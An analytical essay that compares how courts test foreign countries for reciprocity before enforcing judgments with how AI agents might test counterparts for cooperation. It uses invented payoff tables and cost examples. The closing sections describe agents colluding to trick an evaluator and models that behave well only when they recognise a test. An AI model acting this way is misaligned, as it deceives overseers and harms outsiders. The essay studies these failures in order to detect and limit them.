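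Some countries may instead keep the condition because they distrust foreign courts. Bonomi suspects that governments often restrict foreign judgments for this reason, although they seldom admit it. Reciprocity is a poor test of whether a court can be trusted. Denmark and Finland enforce foreign judgments only under a treaty, so their own judgments could fail a reciprocity test abroad even if nobody doubted their judges' honesty. A country with corrupt courts could pass by enforcing every foreign judgment it received. The American uniform acts address distrust more directly by requiring that foreign courts be impartial.

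## What proof of reciprocity costs and who pays for it

Egypt and Tunisia show how much can depend on what counts as evidence, who has to produce it and what happens if nobody does. The table compares all nine cases on these points and on who bears the loss when the test produces the wrong result.

| Case | Evidence accepted | Who bears the burden | Default | Who pays for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
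| **Programs that search for proofs** | Source code | The counterpart with DupocBot, the tester with CupodBot | DupocBot refuses, CupodBot cooperates | A wrongly refused counterpart, or a tester that trusts a defector |
| **Language models that read strategies** | A written strategy or code | No fixed rule | Whatever the model infers | Mostly the agent whose strategy the model misreads |
| **Language models that see past conduct** | Recent moves | No fixed rule | Varies by model and game | Both sides after a false rejection, the tester after a false acceptance |
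| **Certificates and contracts** | Signed certificates, or a proof for each action | The agent making the request | Refuse | An honest agent that fails the check, or a host that admits a bad one |
| **American rules on foreign judgments** | Foreign statutes, cases and expert opinion | The creditor in Arizona, in effect the debtor in Texas | Follows the burden | The creditor or the debtor |
| **German, American and South African reward laws** | Foreign law, progress towards it, or a minister's designation | Mostly the foreign country | Refuse, apart from interim protection for chips | Policyholders, chip designers and creditors |
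| **Chinese, Japanese and German courts** | A past case, likely practice or, lately in China, foreign law | The creditor in China | Usually refuse, though Berlin went first | Mostly the creditor |
| **American inheritance laws** | Foreign law, official practice and experts | The heir, except in California from 1945 to 1947 | Refuse | Mostly the heir |
| **Egypt and Tunisia** | Foreign law, or lately a treaty in Egypt | Egyptian judges must check, Tunisian debtors must disprove | Egypt refuses, Tunisia enforces | The creditor in Egypt, the debtor in Tunisia |

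### Who can produce the evidence

In most of these cases, the party asking for cooperation must prove reciprocity. This requirement encourages openness only if that party controls the evidence. An AI agent may find the proof easy to provide, because its owner can publish its code or prompt. Xia could not do the same in Tokyo, because only a Chinese court could have created the precedent that the judges asked about, and she could not make one do so.

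The party that runs the test may also have little reason to run it well. A court loses nothing from a false rejection and does not pay for the experts. Some testers, such as Oregon and the dictators in Glass's tournament, even gain from false rejections.

An AI system has a default way of treating unknown partners even if its designers don't choose one. In the first round of the reputation games that Tewolde and colleagues ran, before any partner had a record, the models other than Gemini defected 50% to 100% of the time in the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma. Their instructions to maximise points had in effect made refusing to cooperate the default.

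### Three ways to divide the work

John Coyle describes on Transnational Litigation Blog several ways Congress could implement a national reciprocity condition for foreign judgments. Three of them have rough equivalents among AI systems.

With a central list, the State Department would decide which countries reciprocate, and judges would look up the answer. The nearest AI design is a shared registry of approved agents, or the federation that Nguyen and Husain built, in which organisations recognise one another's certificates and can revoke a partner. Someone investigates once and everyone else uses the result. The State Department's list would record how foreign courts treat American judgments, but a certificate identifies an agent's organisation and perhaps its software, without showing whether the agent reciprocates. An agent's model can also change overnight, while a country's law on judgments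 usually changes slowly.

If the party seeking cooperation had to prove reciprocity, an American court would treat a foreign judgment as unenforceable until the creditor proved that the foreign country would enforce an American one. DupocBot also refuses by default, and cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other agent will cooperate. But DupocBot has to search for that proof itself, so the work falls on the agent testing for reciprocity. The Airlock is closer to the legal rule in this respect because it makes an agent supply a proof before each action, though the proof shows only that the agent is keeping to a contract.

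**Disproof by the party resisting enforcement.** Under this rule, a foreign judgment is enforceable unless the debtor proves that the foreign country would not reciprocate. Tunisia follows this rule. CupodBot loosely resembles it, since it cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. But a court can rely on the debtor, who has money at stake, to look for evidence against the foreign country, while CupodBot has to do its own search. An AI system could create a role like the debtor's by paying other agents to report defectors, although they would then have a reason to make false reports.

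### Making the burden lighter

The American Law Institute considered placing the burden of proof on either party before its 2005 proposal placed it on the debtor, the party resisting enforcement. Ballard's *Turnabout Is Fair Play* reproduces a 2004 draft that printed the two versions side by side in brackets. The Institute reports that its members backed reciprocity at two successive annual meetings on condition that the debtor bore the burden.

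The draft contained several devices for keeping the inquiry cheap, whichever side had the burden:

- The debtor had to raise the issue first and be specific about it, so undisputed cases needed no research.
- A judge could do without experts if the foreign law was clear.
- If the foreign country enforced other countries' judgments without a treaty, the judge could treat that as a sign that it would enforce American ones.
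- If the foreign country had its own reciprocity condition, the judge could assume that the new American law satisfied it. Two countries with such conditions would then not have to wait for each other.
- The court could make the debtor put up security. Ballard thinks this was to stop debtors from spending the money while the court investigated.

The draft also let the Secretary of State negotiate agreements with other countries. An agreement would prove reciprocity, but the lack of one would not disprove it. Under South Africa's insolvency act, by contrast, a country that the minister has not listed gets nothing. When officials may be slow to update a list, it is safer if being left off does not count against anyone. An AI registry could likewise let listed agents skip the reciprocity test and let unlisted ones take it.

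A reciprocity condition probably adds material expense, because proving reciprocity requires research into what another country's courts would do. The Californian heirs needed professors of Soviet law for a similar inquiry. Ballard, who supports the condition, sees no reason to think it would add such expense, since creditors already have to overcome other grounds for refusal. But most of those grounds concern the original case, whose records the parties already have.

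According to the prefatory note to the Uniform Law Commission's 2005 act, the drafters left reciprocity out because, after much discussion, they found insufficient evidence that requiring it would do more than the existing approach to get American judgments enforced abroad. They also thought certainty helped international trade. Trooboff (2024) describes the decision as a rejection "without detailed study". The drafters had in effect put the burden of proof on the supporters of reciprocity, who could offer little evidence beyond California's response to Germany.

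For foreign judgments, it is better to make the debtor disprove reciprocity, as Tunisia does, than to make the creditor prove it. The debtor looks for actual refusals or restrictive laws, which can be found if they exist, whereas the creditor may have to look for a precedent that was never set.

An AI agent that risks being exploited should usually require its counterpart to prove that it will reciprocate, if the counterpart can show its code or accept enforceable terms. If the counterpart cannot prove this, the same rule excludes it. The agent then has to decide whether to risk cooperating with a stranger, which depends on how common defectors are and what resources a test requires.

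### When a test is worth its cost

The following calculation uses invented numbers to show how these quantities interact. Suppose an agent meets a stranger once. It gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both refuse, and 0 if it cooperates with a defector. A reciprocator refuses anyone who refuses it. Four numbers describe the test and the population:

- p is the share of strangers who would reciprocate.
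- m is the false-rejection rate, the chance that the test fails a reciprocator.
- f is the false-acceptance rate, the chance that it passes a defector.
- c is the cost of each test.

An agent that always cooperates earns 2p on average, and one that never cooperates earns 1. An agent that tests every stranger and cooperates with those who pass earns

1 + p(1 − m) − (1 − p)f − c.

It starts with the 1 point it would get by refusing everybody. It gains a point whenever a reciprocator passes, loses a point whenever a defector passes, and pays c every time. If the test is wrong about one reciprocator in ten and one defector in ten, and costs 0.05, the results are:

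| Share of reciprocators | Always cooperate | Never cooperate | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | **1.00** | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | **1.35** |
| 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.00 | **1.65** |
| 0.85 | **1.70** | 1.00 | **1.70** |
| 0.90 | **1.80** | 1.00 | 1.75 |

Testing strangers for reciprocity is the best policy when between 15% and 85% of them would reciprocate. Outside that range, either reciprocators or defectors are too rare for testing to be worthwhile.

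A test that took fewer points to run would not help much at the top of the range. Out of 100 strangers at p = 0.9, the test saves nine points by rejecting nine of the ten defectors and loses nine by wrongly rejecting nine of the 90 reciprocators. It therefore gains nothing, even if running it takes no points. Once reciprocators are that common, only a lower false-rejection rate can make testing worthwhile.

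A court loses nothing by enforcing a judgment from a country that doesn't reciprocate, so its payoff in that case is 1 rather than 0. Always cooperating then earns 1 + p, while testing earns 1 + p(1 − m) − c. If the test costs anything, testing earns less for every value of p, so only bargaining power can justify it.

### If everyone stops testing

The calculation treats p as fixed, but the policies agents choose will change it. Suppose 90% of agents would reciprocate, and all of them notice that always cooperating earns more than testing. Once they stop testing, a defector collects 3 points from each of them while an honest agent collects 2. Because defectors earn more, their share grows until p falls below 0.85 and testing becomes worthwhile again. Every agent would rather leave the testing to others, since a test lowers the score of the agent that runs it but protects everyone by deterring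 defectors.

We can use the same invented numbers to work out how many agents must test for defectors to score less than honest agents. Let s be the share of cooperative agents that test, and suppose the others cooperate with anyone. On average, a defector who meets these agents scores 3 − 1.8s, and an honest agent scores 2 − 0.1s. The defector scores less when s is above about 0.59, so roughly six in ten cooperative agents have to test. Fewer would test if each considered only its own score.

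The formula also leaves out the counterpart's losses. A reciprocator that fails the test gets 1 instead of 2, as does the tester, so each false rejection loses the pair two points while the tester counts only one. An agent that ignores the counterpart's loss will test more than is good for honest agents as a group.

### Spot checks

An agent could save money by testing only some strangers. In one-off meetings, this can't earn it a higher score than the better of testing everyone and testing no one. If it tests half of them when p = 0.9, for example, it earns 1.775, halfway between those two scores. Any extra benefit can come only from deterrence, and the agent shares that benefit with everyone else.

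Spot checks are more useful with a partner the agent will meet again, because each result also helps it predict what the partner will do in later rounds. In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) modelled this with repeated games in which an agent loses points each time it checks whether its partner cooperated. In their main example, a check deducts 0.25 points, and mutual cooperation earns 1 point more per round than mutual defection. Tit for tat has to check every round, so checking uses up a quarter of that gain.

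The comparison strategy plays tit for tat until the partner has cooperated three more times than it has defected. Then it cooperates without checking in three quarters of rounds and checks in the rest. If it catches a defection, it returns to tit for tat permanently. Over 50 rounds with an honest partner, it makes about 15 checks instead of 50.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trusting strategy, which checks only occasionally, was the most common when checking was moderately costly. When checking cost more, unconditional defectors became the most common, but there was still more cooperation than without the trusting strategy. Occasional checking also limited the damage from accidental defections. Tit for tat retaliates against every one, which can start a long series of reprisals, while an agent that isn't checking at that moment keeps cooperating.

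The obvious way to exploit such an agent is to behave well until it relaxes and then defect, and Perret and colleagues included a strategy that does this. If the agent checks 25% of the time, the exploiter gets about four profitable rounds before a check catches it. At 4%, it gets about 21 in a 50-round game. Cutting the rate of checks from 25% to 4% reduced cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma but increased it in games where defecting was less tempting.

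### Shared registries

A shared registry would save little time on the software checks themselves, because they are already fast. Nguyen and Husain measured 174 microseconds for each request, which adds about 0.02% to a model call that lasts a second. Verifying identities and certificates took about 151 of those microseconds, and comparing the agent's model and tools with the approved versions took 0.2.

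Most of the work comes before the first request, when organisations decide whom to trust. Each pair has to exchange public keys, which means 28 exchanges for the eight simulated organisations and 4,950 for a hundred. Each organisation also keeps its own list of revoked agents. A common registry would replace most of this duplicated work.

A registry can also reduce the testing needed by making defectors known to everyone. The refusal of Gomi's claim spread similarly through the Japanese courts without a formal registry. In the numerical example above, if an agent that fails a test also loses 10 points in later business, the share of agents that must test to make defecting unprofitable falls from 59% to about 10%. But an honest agent that fails by mistake now loses 11 points instead of 1. A shared registry therefore needs a way to correct its entries, and handling appeals will use up some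 of the savings.

### Saving tests for high stakes

Proving reciprocity often costs about the same whether the favour is large or small. A day of Harold Berman's testimony cost less than 1% of the $55,000 at stake in *Larkin*, but the same fee could have used up a small inheritance. A state that wanted to keep its reciprocity condition could have exempted small estates, sparing the heirs least able to pay for proof.

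The same reasoning applies to agents. At p = 0.88, the invented test improves the tester's average score by 0.02, but running it takes away 0.05, so it isn't worth running. If the stakes were three times as large, the improvement would be 0.06 and the test would be worth running. A purchasing agent might therefore share a routine delivery date with anyone, but test a competitor before handing over a year of data on failing parts.

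A defector could avoid the test by asking for the data in parts, each too small to trigger it. The agent should therefore add up what it has given each partner and run the test when the total becomes large. It must also recognise a partner that returns under a new name, so it needs some proof of identity even for small favours.

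## Failures the cases share and the limits of the comparison

A reciprocity test that is worth using on average can still go wrong, and courts and AI agents tend to make the same mistakes. Not all the legal lessons apply to AI agents. Unlike a court, an AI agent can publish its code, run as thousands of copies, deal with the same partner thousands of times and accept terms that software enforces. But an agent's model can change with an update or behave differently during a test, and someone can build an agent to look cooperative.

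### Deadlock between cautious parties

In a deadlock, each side waits for evidence that only the other can create. Chinese and Japanese courts spent decades refusing each other's commercial judgments, and each refusal counted against the next creditor. In the simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, cautious programs mostly defected when they had too little information about each other, but the same programs cooperated when they had more. If both sides keep refusing and neither can point to anything worse than an earlier refusal, they are probably in a deadlock.

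One side has to cooperate first, which is much easier for agents that meet often. With the usual payoffs, an agent that cooperates while its partner refuses gets 0 points instead of 1. If the partner then starts to cooperate, the agent gains one more point in every later round. With 100 rounds to come, going first is worthwhile if there is more than a 1% chance that the partner will respond. By contrast, the Chinese and Japanese courts had only a handful of opportunities in twenty years.

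Agents can also use an enforceable contract that commits both sides at once. Courts can't sign contracts, but their governments can bind them by treaty. The EU joined the Hague Judgments Convention in 2022, three years after its adoption. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU signs up to commercial-law convention* quotes the EU's justice commissioner as saying the treaty becomes more powerful as more states join. Two agents, by contrast, can benefit from a contract without waiting for anyone else.

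Deadlock should therefore be a smaller problem for AI agents, except when they all follow the same cautious policy. Courts in Berlin and Singapore could break the deadlock with China because their policy differed from that of Chinese courts. If one developer gives a million agents the same cautious default, none of them will go first.

### Honest counterparts with the wrong evidence

A test can reject an honest counterpart because the counterpart's evidence comes in a form the tester doesn't consider. Foreign judges who read only statutes missed the American case law, and DupocBot defects against cooperative programs whose code is too complicated for its proof search.

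The tester can't detect these mistakes from its own results, because it never learns what a rejected counterpart would have done. When the stakes are low, it can find out by cooperating with a small random sample of the counterparts that fail its test and counting how many reciprocate. If many do, it should accept other kinds of evidence and tell rejected counterparts what was missing.

American states responded with statutes, which are good evidence of how a state's judges will rule because the judges have to apply them. An agent can publish far more than a state can, but a partner may learn little from what it publishes. Most readers can't predict how an agent will act from the billions of numbers in its neural network, and a model may not follow its published prompt.

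*Treaty-Following AI* proposes to tie conduct more closely to text by having states deploy agents that follow instructions unless doing so would break a designated treaty. Another state could then read the treaty to learn what those agents would refuse to do, without trusting every official who gives them orders. The proposal is also meant to reduce the need for intrusive monitoring, which can expose a state's secrets. But it works only if developers can make agents follow a legal text reliably, and the other state would still need proof that the agents in use were built this way.

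The lesson that a clear written policy prevents false rejections therefore applies better to short programs than to language models.

### From conduct to character

Testers may have little evidence of what a counterpart would do, but they usually have a general opinion of the counterpart. Oregon's judges began by asking whether Americans could inherit abroad but came to judge Communist governments, until the Supreme Court intervened in *Zschernig*. One strategy in Glass's tournament relied on a language model to decide who seemed "kind or cooperative", and shared with anyone who did.

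A tester has probably made this mistake if no evidence of good conduct could change its answer. It can guard against this by deciding in advance exactly what it wants to know and what would count as proof.

The mistake is easier to detect in an AI agent than in a judge. A designer can give two copies of the agent the same record of a partner's conduct under different company names. If the copies reach different decisions, the name is affecting the result. A judge can't forget a case and decide it again. Detection is also more urgent for AI agents, because every copy of a biased agent will have the same bias.

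Still, an AI agent has a better reason than a court to look beyond conduct. A model may have a perfect record because it recognises tests and behaves well in them, so a deceptive model could easily exploit a rule that allowed only evidence of past conduct. The legal lesson is therefore weaker here. How a model's developer trained it and what its owner told it to do are relevant if they help predict whether it will reciprocate.

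### Evidence that has gone out of date

In *Hilton*, Justice Gray checked that French courts still followed an old precedent. A tester that judged GPT-5.2 by the record of GPT-4o would have skipped that check. Evidence may be out of date if the counterpart has changed since it was gathered, or if predictions start to fail after an update. The remedy is to check again whenever the law or the model changes.

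This lesson applies more strongly to AI because an agent's owner can rewrite its prompt without telling anyone, whereas legislatures normally publish new laws. Attestation would show that the prompt had changed, but not how the change would affect the agent's behavior.

However, AI agents can replace old evidence much faster than courts can. Two agents that deal with each other 1,000 times a day produce 100 new observations in about two and a half hours. A Chinese court took seven years to respond to the Berlin ruling. But observations of small favours may not show what an agent will do when it has more to gain by defecting.

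### Losses for people who cannot change the policy

A refusal may hurt someone who has no say in the counterpart's policy, as happened to the women who lost their maintenance cases in Jordan. In Glass's tournament, a model's cybersecurity filter blocked a harmless strategy whose author could not have changed the filter.

If refusals continue and the policy stays the same, the condition is probably pressuring the wrong people. The condition has no value as pressure unless the tester can get its reasons to someone who sets the policy, though the tester may still need it for protection.

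The problem is smaller when an agent's owner sets its policy, because the owner can change a prompt in minutes. It is just as serious when the behaviour comes from the model's training, because a small business has little more influence over a large AI developer than a creditor has over a parliament.

### How a test discourages honest people

The chilling effect that may keep creditors away from Chinese courts has a longer history in free-speech law. *Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022) traces the term to a 1951 article on civil liberties. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an Alabama rule that made critics of officials prove their statements were true. Justice Brennan wrote that people might withhold even true criticism because they doubted they could prove it in court or feared the expense. A creditor who has to prove reciprocity has the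 same worries about proof and expense.

In 1978, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer developed a general theory of the chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful activities because the law is uncertain, courts make mistakes and defending a case costs money. He distinguished this from the deterrence of unlawful conduct, which is the purpose of the law. Similarly, a reciprocity test is supposed to discourage defectors, and it has a chilling effect only when it discourages honest counterparts.

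Uncertainty about enforcement raises the smallest claim worth pursuing. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2021), which considered whether the EU should join the Hague convention, estimates that 80 hours of a lawyer's time on an enforcement case in Australia would cost at least €25,740. By a rough calculation, a creditor with a 60% chance of success would need a claim of about €43,000 to break even. If the chance fell to 30%, the claim would have to be twice as large, about €86,000.

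Penney objects that people seldom reason this way. Psychological experiments contradict the assumption that people weigh costs and benefits rationally, and many know too little about the law for it to affect their decisions. Penney argues that people who feel watched or threatened conform to what they think others expect, especially when the threat is personal.

This criticism applies less to a company that asks its lawyers whether a claim is worth pursuing. Schauer's theory may fit an AI agent even better if it is instructed to maximise profit. Such an agent could learn to avoid every partner whose test costs more than the exchange is likely to earn.

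### Claims that never reach a court

Court records don't include creditors who never sue or deals that traders turn down for fear of a dispute. Ballard quotes an argument that traders without reliable enforcement pass up exchanges that would have benefited them and others. Fewer recorded refusals could therefore mean either that courts have become more generous or that creditors have stopped suing.

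Coyle's collection of federal complaints, described in the abstract Cuniberti posted, can add claims that the parties later settled or dropped, but not claims that nobody filed.

The main evidence on creditors' decisions comes from the European Commission, which found that some parties prefer to accept an immediate loss rather than pursue a claim abroad. It says that proving reciprocity from past cases can be slow and expensive, and that smaller companies suffer most from the difficulty of enforcing judgments abroad. Large companies can avoid the problem by agreeing to arbitration, because most countries enforce arbitrators' awards under a separate treaty. Arbitration costs about €20,000 on average, and lawyers told the Commission's contractor that it makes sense only for contracts worth well over €1 million.

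The Commission also estimated that creditors bring about 770 judgments a year to the EU from eight large economies, including the United States, China and Japan, but take only about 150 EU judgments to those countries. It would expect the two numbers to be similar between trading partners. It suggests that the difficulty of enforcing judgments abroad may deter European creditors, but also that the figure of 150 is probably a substantial undercount, because European courts don't handle those cases.

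Creditors took an estimated 13 EU judgments to China, which requires reciprocity, and 11 to Canada, although the EU trades far more with China. The reciprocity requirement may have deterred creditors from taking judgments to China, but they may also have used arbitration more there. With numbers this small, a few missing cases would change the comparison.

The survey evidence is also thin. The Commission's public consultation drew only 13 replies, and eight of those respondents (about 62%) said that certainty about enforcement was very important in deciding whether to sue someone outside the EU. A separate survey had 52 respondents, of whom 45 were legal professionals, and the vast majority of the 52 had never tried to enforce an EU judgment outside the EU. That survey could provide little evidence about creditors who gave up before they hired a lawyer.

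Research on chilling effects in general has had similar problems. Penney cites reviews that called the evidence "flimsy" and "scarce and scattered". More recent studies have measured behaviour directly, and some found that people changed how they used Wikipedia and Google after learning about US government surveillance. Nobody seems to have done a comparable study of reciprocity conditions.

### Counting the exchanges that agents abandon

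A designer of AI agents could measure a chilling effect much more easily. Each agent could record every exchange it considers, including those it never proposes, and note whether it stopped before asking, during the test or after a refusal. These records would show at which stage exchanges fail, but the agent's stated reason for stopping might be wrong.

An experiment would be more reliable. The designer could choose partners at random and waive the reciprocity test for them in low-stakes exchanges. The designer would have to tell these partners about the waiver in advance, because a partner that still expected a test might not ask for cooperation.

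Suppose 1,000 partners face the test and propose 120 exchanges, while another 1,000 face no test and propose 300. The test has discouraged 180 proposals, but some of these would have come from defectors. To find out how many, the designer has to cooperate with everyone who asks in both groups, whatever the test result, and see who reciprocates. The results might look like this:

| | Test required | Test waived | Discouraged by the test |
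|---|---|---|---|
| **Partners that reciprocate** | 110 | 240 | 130 |
| **Partners that defect** | 10 | 60 | 50 |

In this invented example, the test keeps away 50 defectors but also prevents 130 honest exchanges. With the usual payoffs, the tester would have gained 1 point from each honest exchange and lost 1 point to each defector, so it would do better without the test. An ordinary log would contain only the 120 proposals that arrived.

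The designer could also run copies of the agents in a simulated market, with and without the test. This would be cheaper and would not put real partners at risk, but agents that recognised the simulation might behave differently in a real market.

### When cooperation harms someone else

Reducing these failures would produce more cooperation, which is not always good for people outside it. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes collusion as covert or coordinated cooperation at the expense of competitors, consumers or society. One of its examples is pricing agents that arrive at prices above the competitive level by themselves. If two such agents each gain 1 point and their customers lose 3 in total, both agents could pass a reciprocity test despite an overall loss of 1 point.

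Agents can also cooperate against the people overseeing them, for example by not reporting each other's misconduct. Duclaux and colleagues cite August 2026 reports of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to obtain information for others.

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) points out that that incident harmed Hugging Face and left none of the agents worse off. It therefore defines collusion by harm to other agents or outsiders, whatever the colluding agents think they have gained. A benchmark that counted only the agents' own payoffs could score the same behaviour as a success. Tewolde and colleagues give a similar warning about their own research on sustaining cooperation.

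Researchers can look for this loss by measuring how well the agents do the task their designer set. *Colosseum* (2026) compares a group's result on that task with the best possible result. A shortfall may mean that some agents are pursuing a different goal together, but it can also come from ordinary mistakes. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) considers how to adapt measures against human collusion to AI systems, but says there is still no systematic understanding of how to do so.

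Courts face a milder version of this problem. Two countries could reliably enforce each other's judgments and still harm a debtor who never had a fair hearing, so the American uniform acts let courts refuse such judgments even when the foreign country reciprocates. AI agents need similar limits on what they may help each other do, and need them more because outsiders have less chance to object. A debtor can contest a foreign judgment in court before anyone collects the money, but a customer may never learn that two pricing agents have cooperated.

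Transparency between agents also makes collusion easier, so overseers should be able to see at least as much about the agents as the agents can see about each other.
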